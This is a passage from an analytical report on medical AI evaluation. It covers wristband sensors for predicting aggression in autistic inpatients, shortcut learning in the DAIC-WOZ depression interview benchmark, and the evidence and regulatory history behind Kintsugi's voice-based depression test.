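Every 15 seconds, the software looked back over the previous one to three minutes and estimated whether an episode of any kind would occur in the next one to three. The best-known result is for the three-minute version, which predicted whether an episode would occur at some point in the next three minutes. A warning counts as correct whether it comes 170 seconds before the episode or five, and five seconds is not enough time to do much. HCPLive's *Wearable Biosensors Predicts Aggressive Behaviors in Autism, Study Finds* nevertheless reported that the model predicted aggression "3 minutes before it happened", and the paper's own summary uses similar words.

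### What is behind the 0.80

Imbiriba and colleagues compared three kinds of model and considered logistic regression the best overall because it was the most consistent. Its AUROC for the three-minute prediction was 0.80. That test was easier in two ways than the task a hospital would face.

The first is how the researchers divided the data. They trained the model on the first 80% of every session and tested it on the last 20%, so it had already learned from the same patient on the same day. This is a much fairer test than a random split, but it does not show how well the model would work for a new patient.

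The second limitation is that the model's inputs included the episodes observers had logged and the time since the last one. A ward could supply this information only if someone recorded every episode as it happened, so the result does not show how well a wristband would predict aggression on its own. The test also included moments when an episode was already under way, when predicting more aggression is of little use.

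The researchers also ran stricter tests, including one on patients whose data they had not used to train the model. Separately, they excluded moments during episodes and measured time from the end of the previous episode instead of its start.

| Logistic regression, three-minute prediction | Moments inside episodes kept | Moments inside episodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Last fifth of each session | 0.80 | 0.75 |
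| New patients | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The bottom right score comes from the test closest to real use, and its 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.79. It is clearly better than guessing, and the drop from 0.80 is modest. A support vector machine, another type of model, looked better at first but dropped much further. With new patients, it scored 0.82 with the moments inside episodes included and 0.60 without them, so it had apparently learned mostly to recognise aggression in progress.

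All four figures in the table come from models that still had the logged episodes as an input. The paper's main text never gives a number for how well the wristband's signals predict aggression by themselves; that score appears only as points on a chart and in the supplement. The text does report "considerable performance improvements" in every experiment when the model also had the episode history, so the signals alone did worse.

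The history can matter so much because episodes can come in clusters. If a girl bites her hand 20 times in ten minutes and then not again all day, a rule that predicts another episode whenever there has been one in the last three minutes would anticipate most of those bites without any sensor. It would miss only the first bite, which is the one staff need to know about, since they are already at her side by the second. A useful test would therefore score the model only on episodes that follow, say, half an hour of calm. The published averages mix these with episodes in the middle of a cluster.

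The signals may matter more for predicting some behaviours than others. Self-injury was the easiest to predict when the model had the episode history, but aggression towards others was the easiest to predict from the signals alone. This fits the first table, where self-injury was the most frequent behaviour and some patients repeated it hundreds of times.

### Individual models and later sessions

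In the larger study, a shared model did better than models trained on a single patient, the opposite of what the pilot had suggested. When the team trained a model on some of a patient's sessions and tested it on that patient's other sessions, the AUROC was 0.56 for aggression towards others (barely above chance), 0.62 for tantrums and meltdowns, and 0.69 for self-injury. A shared model tested on patients it had not been trained on scored higher on all three, with 0.72 for aggression towards others.

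The likely reason is a shortage of examples, since a model cannot learn the signs that precede a patient's attacks from only one attack. Warning signs may still differ from patient to patient, but a hospital could not expect to build a good individual model from a few days of observation. The average stay was 37 days, and half the patients had five sessions or fewer.

As a compromise, the team used the shared model's own predictions to label a new patient's recordings, then retrained the model on them. This raised the score for at least three-quarters of patients, without anyone having to watch and code their behaviour.

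The median AUROC also fell over time, from 0.80 in patients' first three sessions to 0.64 in sessions 22 and later. The model may have become less accurate because patients change during a hospital stay, as do their medication and surroundings. But few patients had close to 22 sessions, so the later figure may instead reflect a few people whose aggression was hard to predict from the start.

### How often would the alarm be wrong?

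An AUROC alone doesn't show whether the wristband would be useful, because that also depends on the cut-off score that triggers the alarm. Imbiriba and colleagues set no cut-off, and say that the trade-off between missed episodes and false alarms needs to be worked out with clinicians and caregivers.

The choice is difficult because false alarms add up when a system makes frequent decisions. A system that decides every 15 seconds makes 240 decisions an hour. If its specificity is 90%, which would be respectable in a one-off screening test, it wrongly raises the alarm on 10% of calm moments. A patient who stays calm for the whole hour will then set off about 24 false warnings.

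If a patient has one episode an hour, 12 of the 240 decisions fall in the three minutes before it, and a warning at any of those 12 would be correct. The table is based on an assumed AUROC of 0.80 and scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the moments before an episode and one for all others. These figures are illustrative, not results from the study.

| Calm moments wrongly flagged | False warnings per hour | Correct warnings per hour (of 12) | Share of warnings that are correct |
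|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 5.6 | 20% |
| 5% | 11 | 3.9 | 25% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.5 | 40% |

A strict threshold keeps the alarms tolerable, but the system then flags only about one in eight of the moments it should. On a ward where ten patients wore the band, the hourly figures would be ten times as high.

The real number of interruptions would probably be lower. Two decisions 15 seconds apart use mostly the same data, so false warnings would come in runs, and the software could merge each run into one alert. How much this would help depends on how long the runs last.

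*Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting* (Kartha, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of nine male residents, aged 10 to 21, of a New York State centre for people with complex disabilities. They wore a band on the wrist or ankle for 111 hours of classes. The software predicted challenging behaviour ten minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.78 on students it had not seen in training, about the same as in the hospital study. At the threshold the researchers used, it flagged 55% of the moments it should have, and about two in three alerts were false. For individual students, the share of correct alerts ranged from 7% to 49%.

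Kartha and colleagues argue that this may be acceptable, because a missed episode can end in injury while a false alert takes only a moment of a teacher's attention. They also warn of alert fatigue, in which teachers learn to ignore the system. A teacher could reasonably ignore it for the student whose alerts were wrong more than nine times in ten.

Most of the behaviours were not dangerous either. The most common was stereotypy (repetitive movements such as jumping), with over 1,200 events compared with about 100 of aggression. A version of the model that predicted the type of behaviour identified 2% of the aggression and 1% of the self-injury. Performance also hardly fell when the researchers extended the prediction from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The signs of an outburst should be clearer just before it happens, so this suggests that the model may partly be recognising restless students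 or lessons.

### When arousal and behaviour do not match

The case for using a wristband assumes that distress builds up in the body before it shows. This is often plausible, but arousal and aggression can also occur separately. *Beyond the Outburst* (Lin, Westover and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes irritability, an inner state of lowered tolerance and heightened arousal, from aggression, which is something a person does. It reports that roughly a quarter of self-injury persists through "automatic reinforcement", meaning that the act itself is rewarding regardless of how other people respond. A boy who bites his hand for the sensation may not be upset beforehand, so his pulse may not predict the bite.

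Some autistic people react to overload with a shutdown, withdrawing instead of lashing out. Lin and colleagues describe this mainly in adults without an intellectual disability. If a girl on the ward goes silent in a noisy dining room with her heart racing, and the band raises the alarm, the study's scoring would count that as a false warning because she attacked no one, even though she may badly need help.

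Imbiriba and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their software predicts aggressive acts, which observers can see and agree on. They describe their aim as finding indicators of "impending aggressive behaviors", so the software does not have to identify whether a patient is angry, frightened or in pain. Barrett's objection that no emotion has a fixed bodily pattern therefore does not apply directly, since a model can predict hitting without identifying the emotion, if any, behind it. But the warning does not include a reason, so staff who do not know whether the patient is hungry, hurt or bored still have to work out what would help.

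It is also unclear how much of the prediction comes from physiological changes rather than movement. In the classroom study, movement contributed an average of 90% of the model's decision, sweating 8% and skin temperature 2%. *Feasibility of forecasting self-injurious behavior among autistic youth using wearable sensors* (2026) compared models that used only motion, only physiology or both in nine young people, and found no significant difference between them. Nine people are too few to show that the signals are equally good, but neither study provides evidence that heart and sweat signals add much to predictions based on movement.

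This matters because staff can see movement themselves. An experienced nurse notices when a patient starts to pace. The band may still be useful because it monitors patients continuously, but the hospital study did not ask staff to make their own predictions, so we don't know whether the software would have given them any new information.

### Who wears the band, and who agreed to it

Of the 86 patients enrolled in the 2023 study, eight left hospital before they could be observed and another eight could not wear the band. The reasons staff gave most often for not wearing it were sensitivity to touch and "general behavioral noncompliance," a phrase that could describe a child refusing to take part.

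A later study, *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* (Taylor, Peura and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at whether patients would accept the same wristband. The researchers offered it to 77 young inpatients and counted it as acceptable if a patient wore it once for 15 minutes without a problem. Even by this lenient test, 18 patients refused the band, took it off or became distressed, and 16 of them were minimally speaking. The band was unacceptable to 40% of the minimally speaking patients and about 5% of the rest, although it is meant to help patients who cannot report distress in words.

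Parents or guardians gave legal consent for everyone in these studies. Assent is the young person's own agreement, and someone who does not speak has to give or withhold it in other ways. Taylor and colleagues introduced the band at calm times of day, explained it with pictures or gestures where necessary and let patients handle it first. They treated scratching at the band, trying to remove it, turning away or hiding from the researchers as signs of discomfort and stopped if these continued. Most patients who wore the band chose to cover it with a colourful sweatband, which gave them some say in how they wore it and may have helped them forget it was there.

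Some patients earned food or time on an iPad for wearing the band. Such rewards are ordinary practice in behavioural therapy, but they make assent harder to interpret, because a child may put up with an unpleasant strap to get the reward. The patients were also taking part in research, so one who pulled the band off could leave the study. If a hospital made the band part of its safety routine, staff would have a reason to put it back on.

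Of the 70 patients in the 2023 study who could wear the wristband, 63 were White, five were Black, and only eight were girls. Skin colour may affect the optical pulse sensor, but five Black patients are far too few to show whether the predictions were worse for them. Imbiriba and colleagues call for larger trials with more diverse participants, including people outside hospital.

### Later devices and a reported accuracy of 99%

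Some later results look much better than 0.73. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors in Individuals with Autism* (Ferina, Dando and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Alban and colleagues that reported 99% accuracy in five children, with heart rate as the most important signal. Five children are too few to support any claim about autistic children in general. High accuracy is also easy to reach when episodes are rare. For the imaginary patient with one episode an hour, software that never gave a warning would be right 95% of the time.

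The method of testing can also produce scores like this. *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026), from Vanderbilt University, reports on 15 autistic children and teenagers who wore a shirt with motion sensors and a small microphone. Seven of them also wore a device on the wrist or ankle that measured pulse and sweating. A clinician deliberately caused mild frustration. For instance, the clinician would take away a favourite object and return it at the first sign of agitation. The researchers trained software to recognise the 15 seconds before that sign.

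The AUROC was 0.724 when they tested the model on whole blocks of time left out of training, but it rose to 0.994, with an accuracy of 97%, when they split the same data at random. The random split had caused the same leakage as in the EEG studies. This shows that a figure close to 99% can come from the split alone, although it does not prove that the five-child study made the same mistake.

The Vanderbilt result is also discouraging for wristbands. In the seven children with the wrist or ankle device, that device alone scored 0.560, compared with 0.699 for all the sensors together. Most of the useful information came from the microphone. The study is small and its target was agitation, which is milder than the hospital patients' behaviour, so it does not contradict the 2023 figures. But it suggests that a child's voice may be more informative than their pulse. A microphone that runs all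 day on a ward would also record everyone near the child.

Romani, D'Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems*, reviewed 13 studies in people with autism and other developmental conditions. Eleven found some relation between the wearable's signals and later behaviour, but the reviewers concluded that problems with the methods weaken claims to predict behaviour more than 30 seconds ahead. Moving a model to new equipment is also difficult. Kartha and colleagues' classroom model did not work on data from another group, recorded with a different band worn on the wrist.

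Qatar University nevertheless has a patent and is looking for commercial partners for SafeSignals, which combines a wearable that measures heart rate, sweating and movement with sensors that monitor the surroundings for possible triggers, and sends alerts to carers. The team, led by the engineer John-John Cabibihan, appears to include the Alban of the five-child study. In pilot sessions, a social robot tried to re-engage children when their stress readings rose, and Cabibihan says this helped them calm down. Varghese (2026) writes in a newspaper report, *QU team develops AI device to detect distress in autistic kids*, that the device "accurately identifies stress and challenging behaviours", but gives no accuracy figure or trial results. To judge the device, a hospital would need to know how often it warns, how often it is wrong, and how children fared without the robot.

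### Help or restraint?

How staff respond to a warning probably matters more than a few points of AUROC. They could turn down the music, offer a break or check whether the patient is in pain. They could also move other patients away, stop an outing, give a sedative or hold the patient down. Kartha and colleagues note that staff sometimes resort to physical restraint or isolation to prevent injury. An early warning might give staff time to avoid this by trying something gentler, or it might lead them to restrain or isolate the patient sooner.

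The blog Autism Answers Back calls this kind of prediction "personalized surveillance" and compares it to predictive policing, in which people face consequences for something they have not yet done. It also objects that prediction helps carers manage autistic people when the effort should go into changing the environment that distresses them. The false-warning figures give the comparison with policing some force. A false alert is harmless if staff respond with a quiet word. But if they respond by removing a boy from his art class, then at the rates in the table he would often miss art because of outbursts he was never going to have, and being led away for no reason might provoke the outburst that staff feared.

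Researchers in the field mostly intend the gentler use. *Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* rejects punitive or coercive responses. Its long-term goal is to alert wearers to their own rising arousal so they can take a break or use a coping strategy they chose in advance. This would answer much of the surveillance objection, at least for people who can understand the alert, but it would require far better sensors than the study used.

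There is little evidence on what happens when ward staff act on warnings of aggression. Romani and colleagues found no clear research supporting intervention in the moments before severe behaviour in this population. Zwilling, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a system for the prediction of challenging behaviors*, built a smart shirt to alert carers in real time. They studied whether users and carers found it acceptable, which does not show whether the alerts reduce harm.

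*Feasibility of Digital Augmentation of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy* (Romanowicz, Saliba and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a proper test, a randomised trial at the Mayo Clinic with 50 children who had behaviour problems. Smartwatches warned parents of likely tantrums so that they could use the skills they had learned in therapy. The trial recruited as many families as planned and showed that the approach was feasible, which was all it was designed to establish. Tantrums at home with a trained parent are also very different from attacks on a hospital ward.

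In a ward trial, every patient who accepts the band could wear it, with the alerts switched on only in randomly chosen weeks. Without that comparison, staff who acted on a warning and saw no episode could not tell whether they had prevented one or responded to a false alarm. The researchers would count episodes and injuries. They would also count every use of restraint, seclusion and sedation, and the hours of activities each patient missed, because the alerts could make the ward safer partly by leading staff to restrict patients more.

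## A depression benchmark that models could pass by reading the interviewer

To build software that detects depression, developers need recordings of people whose symptoms have been measured. Few such recordings are open to researchers, so much of the field relies on one small collection, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). In it, 189 people talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer. "Wizard of Oz" refers to the hidden person who chooses what Ellie says. Those choices turned out to reveal much about whether the participant was depressed.

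### Interviews with Ellie

A team at the University of Southern California designed Ellie to get people talking about psychological distress. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes how two operators ran her: one chose her words and the other chose her nods and smiles. The first operator had 191 ready-made lines, 87 of which were interview questions, such as "what are you like when you don't get enough sleep?" Most of the rest were a good listener's responses, such as "uh huh", "I'm sorry" and "could you tell me more about that?"

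Before the interview, participants filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Researchers count the 57 of 189 participants who scored 10 or more out of 24 as depressed. The reference label is therefore a self-reported symptom score for the previous two weeks, not a diagnosis.

*AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) describes the competition that made DAIC-WOZ a standard test. The organisers gave every team the same sound recordings, transcripts and measurements of facial movement, free for research, so teams could compare methods based on voice, face and words on the same people. They set aside 107 interviews for training, 35 for development (adjusting a model's settings) and 47 for the final test. Because they kept the test labels secret, many later researchers reported scores on the development interviews instead. *A Multi-Probe Audit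 of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of language-based depression detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from DAIC-WOZ or a related collection.

### What Ellie's questions give away

Ellie's operators asked different participants different questions. When a participant said they had been diagnosed with depression, Ellie could ask how long ago, whether they still went to therapy and, if not, why they had stopped. Anyone who heard only Ellie's questions could guess that the participant had reported a diagnosis.

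*DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024), a paper named after the collection, tested whether models could do the same. The researchers used a Longformer, which is a language model suited to long documents, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links interviews to the words in them and learns how strongly each word points to depression. They trained one version of each model on the participants' words and another on Ellie's. They also combined the two versions, flagging a person only when both did.

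They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for people who are depressed and people who are not. The F1 score for depressed people is 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed cases), and the other score is calculated the same way. A perfect model scores 1. Twelve of the 35 people in the development set were depressed, so a model that never flagged anyone would score 0.40. The numbers of mistakes in the table are calculated from the published scores.

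| Words given to the model | Longformer: macro-F1 | Longformer: mistakes in 35 | GCN: macro-F1 | GCN: mistakes in 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant only | 0.72 | 9 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Ellie only | 0.84 | 5 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Both | 0.79 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 |

Both models did better with Ellie's words than with the participant's. The 0.90 was the highest score reported until then from text alone, and the researchers got it by deliberately exploiting the flaw. But each increase in the GCN's score amounts to a difference of one person, so the scores support the claim that Ellie's words are informative more strongly than the claim that they are more informative than the participant's.

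The researchers could also see which words the GCN relied on. In the participant version, these were scattered across the interview, while in the Ellie version they were concentrated in a short stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. In one interview, the model used just four of her questions, all from a passage about diagnosis and therapy. It did not use "have you been diagnosed with depression", probably because Ellie could ask anyone that, whereas she asked the follow-up questions only after a yes. A Longformer scored 0.84 when trained on only the second half of Ellie's lines, the same as with all of them, but 0.60 when trained on only the first half.

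The shortcut works because people who have been treated for depression are more likely to have symptoms now. Suppose a woman has been depressed for a month and has never told a doctor. She says no to the diagnosis question, Ellie moves on, and the model doesn't flag her. Screening is most useful for people like her, and a model that relies on treatment history would tend to miss them.

### The test on other interviews

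*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and two other collections. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. The interviewers were told to say as little as possible. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ to 275 people by adding interviews in which software runs Ellie. The automated Ellie asks most questions in a fixed order, but her responses still depend on the participant's answers. For example, she may say "I'm sorry" when the software detects negative words, so a model that uses her lines is partly relying on another program's assessment of the participant.

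The researchers trained the same two kinds of model on one speaker at a time. ANDROIDS has no transcripts and E-DAIC has them only for participants, so they transcribed both speakers in these collections with speech recognition software. The table gives macro-F1 on development data (for ANDROIDS, an average over five splits).

| Collection | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | GCN, participant | GCN, interviewer |
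|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

These figures are too high, because the team chose the settings that did best on the same data. On the official DAIC-WOZ test set, the GCN's score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with the interviewer's words and from 0.85 to 0.59 with the participant's. Contrary to expectation, the Longformer scored higher with the participant's words (0.68) than with the interviewer's (0.53). On the E-DAIC test set, it scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's. Watawana and colleagues call the bias consistent across datasets and types of model, which is a stronger claim than these test results justify. The results show that an interviewer's words can carry information about the label, but not that they always carry more than the participant's.

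The ANDROIDS result is the hardest to explain, because the GCN relied on prompts about family, work and the past week, which do not obviously reveal depression. The interviewers may have known who was a patient and spoken to them differently, but the study did not test this. Transcription errors could also have contributed. One E-DAIC excerpt has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!", presumably a transcription error.

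### Gender as a shortcut

Four years before the work on Ellie's prompts, *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020) reported a different problem in DAIC-WOZ. In the training set, 17 of the 44 women (39%) and 14 of the 63 men (22%) were depressed. A voice model can therefore improve its score by recognising women's voices and labelling women as depressed more often.

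Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt DepAudioNet, a model from the 2016 competition. Its input is the strength of different sound frequencies over time. They trained it first on the usual data and then on a balanced set with 14 people in each of four groups: depressed women, depressed men, non-depressed women and non-depressed men. Balancing lowered its macro-F1 from 0.63 to 0.54. Before balancing, its F1 score was 0.62 for depressed women but only 0.28 for depressed men, a weakness that the overall figure didn't show.

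Part of the drop may have come from training on fewer recordings, but models that used the raw sound wave lost less than 5% of their score after the same reduction, and some improved slightly. One of them went from 0.27 to 0.60 on depressed men, although the development set included only five.

The official test set is better balanced, with depression in about 30% of both women and men, according to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025). A model that learned to flag women as depressed would gain little there, which is another reason not to rely on scores from the development set.

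### Are the questions legitimate context?

Developers who include the interviewer's words argue that answers make little sense without them. "Not really" could be a good sign after "do you feel down?" and a bad one after "are you sleeping well?" A clinician's choice of question may also reflect expertise. If an experienced psychiatrist asks about something worrying they heard, the question is evidence, and a colleague reading the transcript would use it.

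This is a good argument when the model uses the question to interpret the answer. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) analyses standardised interviews from clinical trials and estimates the severity of each symptom on a depression scale, to support the clinician's rating. Here the question identifies which symptom the patient is talking about. If every patient gets the same questions, a model cannot tell who is depressed from which questions were asked.

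The argument fails when a model relies on the interviewer's questions as evidence and is then used where people ask questions differently. If a clinic's nurse asks every patient "do you still go to therapy?", a model that learned from Ellie to treat this question as a sign of depression might flag them all. If the clinic used a fixed script without follow-ups, the same model might flag nobody. Even with the original interviewer, software that detects a clinician's suspicions and reports them back gives the clinician little new information.

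Ishikawa and Duke suggest a way to keep the context without teaching a model the shortcut. They gave whole E-DAIC conversations to gpt-oss-120b, a general language model, and asked it to estimate PHQ-8 scores without training it on any of them. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on the participants' words. Because the language model was not trained on these interviews, it could not learn from them which of Ellie's prompts went with which label.

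An untrained model could still make the same guess a person would. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) gave 11 smaller language models only the interviewer's side of DAIC-WOZ, without training them on it. Their median AUROC was 0.59. When Lin included the participant's words and varied the models and instructions, the median was 0.75. The interviewer's side therefore gives an untrained model some information, but much less than the participant's words add.

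### Checks that would expose a shortcut

Researchers still use DAIC-WOZ because there are few larger alternatives. Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, acknowledge the problem with Ellie's prompts and report a macro-F1 of 0.90 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.71 on E-DAIC. To judge such a score, readers need to know how well the same model would do with only the interviewer's words, which can be tested without new data. If the interviewer-only version does nearly as well, the full score is poor evidence that the model has learned how depressed people speak.

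Deleting the interviewer's lines is sensible but may not remove the shortcut, because a participant's answer can reveal the question, as in "I haven't gone to therapy since I was a teenager." Ishikawa and Duke found that a text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on passages full of symptom talk than on other passages from the same people, while an audio model's estimate barely changed. They point out that symptom talk is clinically meaningful, but a model that depends on it may not work on ordinary conversation.

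In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) left out Ellie's words because of the shortcut and instead used the length of both speakers' turns and pauses. They warn that the timing of Ellie's turns may still reflect which prompts the operator chose.

Voice models can also score well by recognising the speaker, as in the Parkinson's test. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported 98% accuracy on DAIC-WOZ when the training data included the people in the test, and 59% when it did not. Testing only on people absent from the training data exposes this problem but not the prompt shortcut, because Ellie asks new people the same follow-up questions.

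Testing on a different collection can catch a model that relies on the interviewer, provided the interviewers and questions differ. E-DAIC is a weak choice for a model trained on DAIC-WOZ, since it includes the same 189 people and the same virtual interviewer. Ishikawa and Duke took a published model with an F1 score of about 0.95 on CMDC, a collection of Chinese interviews, and tested it without retraining on MODMA, another Chinese collection. Its macro-F1 was 0.27. The AUROC was 0.67, so the model still ranked people somewhat better than chance, but its cut-off no longer worked. A model built for ANDROIDS fell from 0.96 to 0.24 on E-DAIC, partly because its text component was designed for Italian. Such a drop shows that the original score does not apply elsewhere, but the cause could be the interviewer, the language, the microphones or the definition of depression.

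Researchers should also report how uncertain a score is. The official test set has 47 people, 14 of them depressed. If a model finds 10 of those 14, its sensitivity is 71%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 88%. Kang and colleagues excluded faulty recordings and tested their best model on the remaining 45 people. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 45 people from this group, with replacement, and recalculating the score. The macro-F1 was 0.67, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.81. The same model had scored 0.80 on the development set.

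With intervals this wide, a ranking of models means little. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 versions of a model on E-DAIC's official test set of 56 people. The version that came first had ranked 41st on the other 219 participants. When they redrew the 56 test participants at random, it stayed first only 32% of the time.

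## Kintsugi: a voice test for depression that never reached the clinic as a cleared device

Kintsugi, a start-up in Berkeley, California, avoided some of the problems with DAIC-WOZ by recording thousands of people speaking without an interviewer. It used the recordings to train a voice test for depression, which it hoped to sell in the United States as a medical device. The company closed in February 2026, after about seven years, before the FDA had authorised the test.

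Grace Chang, the founder and chief executive, described the product at a public hearing three months earlier, according to the FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The software analyses a patient's voice in the background while the patient talks to a clinician by video, by phone or in person. It then sends the clinician a signal, which Chang called "a gentle cue for the clinician to explore further". According to Kintsugi's slides for the speech, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the software needs 20 seconds of speech.

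The company wanted the software to respond to how people speak, not what they say. People with depression tend to speak more slowly and pause more, so the software might flag a patient who describes a sore knee in a slow, halting voice, even if they never mention their mood.

### The test against a questionnaire

In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals* (2025), Mazur, Costantino and colleagues tested the first version. They recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and spoke for at least 25 seconds in answer to "How was your day?" Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, the researchers kept 14,898 after removing ineligible participants and unusable recordings. They trained the software on 10,442 of these and evaluated it on the other 4,456. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi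 and had equity in it.

The reference label for depression was a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. The software gave each recording a number from 0 to 1, and reported signs of depression above about 0.56 and no signs below about 0.44. It recommended further evaluation for the 920 people whose numbers fell in between, about a fifth of the total, and the researchers left them out when they calculated accuracy.

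| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a result | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% | 77.5% |
| Black | 72.4% | 75.9% |
| Hispanic | 80.3% | 68.6% |
| White | 70.7% | 72.8% |

If people with high and low questionnaire scores were equally likely to get an undetermined result, the software flagged only about 57% of everyone who scored 10 or more. Leaving out uncertain cases is reasonable if the clinic then gives those patients a questionnaire, but that is extra work.

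The software missed about four in ten men with high scores. However, sensitivity and specificity add up to about 143% for both sexes, which suggests that it separated high from low scorers about equally well in each but gave men lower numbers overall. A lower cut-off for men would catch more high-scoring men but also raise more false alarms. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the software may have learned to treat a masculine voice as a sign of not being depressed, the same shortcut that voice models learned from DAIC-WOZ. It had the information to do so, because its inputs included speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software uses to tell one voice from another (technical appendix, *Mazur Supplemental Materials*, 2025).

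The researchers don't describe a third set of recordings reserved for a final test, and they seem to have also used the evaluation set for tuning. The results may therefore be a little too high, though probably not by much with 4,456 people.

The larger problem is that fewer of the test's flags would likely be correct among ordinary patients. Just over 45% of the study's participants had high PHQ-9 scores, and 69% of the people the test flagged were among them. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 100 of them with major depression, the PHQ-9 gave 85 correct flags and 135 false ones. Suppose the voice test agreed with the questionnaire as well as it did in the study, gave everyone a result, and carried no other information about depression. It would flag about 364 people, of whom 65 (18%) would have major depression, compared with 39% of those flagged by the questionnaire.

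### Is it really the voice?

Kintsugi's former machine learning team described a later model in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026). Abramenko, Stein and Vaz trained it on 23,743 people, who talked about subjects such as a favourite holiday or sport, and tested it on 5,353 others. Their best model had a sensitivity and specificity of 71% against the questionnaires.

The team also trained a model on transcripts alone. For depression, it reached 68.3%, compared with 67.5% for their first model trained on sound alone and 70.0% for an early combination of the two. People's words were therefore about as informative as their voices, even when they were talking about a holiday.

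The sound models may also have picked up some of the words. They were built on Whisper, a network that OpenAI trained to turn speech into text. The team also trained one of them to imitate a combined model that used the transcripts. Leaving out the transcript protects privacy to some extent, but it does not show that a model ignores what people say. Researchers could test this by having depressed and non-depressed people read the same passage aloud.

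### The studies against a clinical interview

Kintsugi also planned to compare its software with the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID-5), because a questionnaire score is not a diagnosis. In the SCID-5, a clinician works through set questions and then makes a diagnosis. *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the public registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the main study, with up to 1,000 English-speaking adults in the United States. Another copy, on Tundra Space, gives a start date of 27 March 2025 and an expected finish in November 2025. Syfrah lists accuracy in subgroups and an analysis of undetermined results among the planned measures.

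Participants had to report some disruption to their daily lives, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating. The study excluded heavy smokers and people with voice disorders, a past stroke or certain neurological diseases. Those exclusions make a fair first test easier, but many patients in a general practice fall into these groups, and software running in the background would analyse their speech too unless someone switched it off.

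Kintsugi had already run smaller studies. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study* describes a completed study of 132 Californians, in which the software analysed sound from the diagnostic interview. Someone with depression spends much of such an interview describing it, so a good result there might not carry over to a call about a prescription. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study* was to include up to 500 people. No accuracy figures from any of the three studies appear to be public, so the published evidence is about how well the software's results agree with questionnaires.

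### Did Kintsugi ever apply to the FDA?

Kintsugi intended to use the FDA's De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent. Before applying, a company can ask the FDA for advice through a pre-submission. Kintsugi did this four times and had a one-hour meeting each time.

| Year | Subjects of the meeting, from the company's slides |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether De Novo was the right route, and what to count as the correct diagnosis |
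| 2023 | Intended use, the correct diagnosis again, pilot results, design of the pivotal study |
| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, the statistical plan, how to settle disputed diagnoses |
| 2025 | Design of studies on clinical utility, precision and how people use the device |

Chang told the hearing that the process was "thoughtful and rigorous, but long", with cycles of 100 days or more. According to Nico's newsletter article *4 Years in Limbo*, Chang said that over $16 million had already been spent and another $1 million to $4 million was needed to finish.

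Accounts conflict on whether Kintsugi had applied for FDA clearance before it closed. AI Directory (2026) dates the closure to 11 February and says Kintsugi could not get clearance in time. Nico describes nearly four years of "waiting for clearance", which suggests the FDA had an application to decide on. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that the money ran out while the company was "waiting for its final submission", and that government shutdowns added to the delay. Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) states that Kintsugi never filed, but it gives no source, and Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications.

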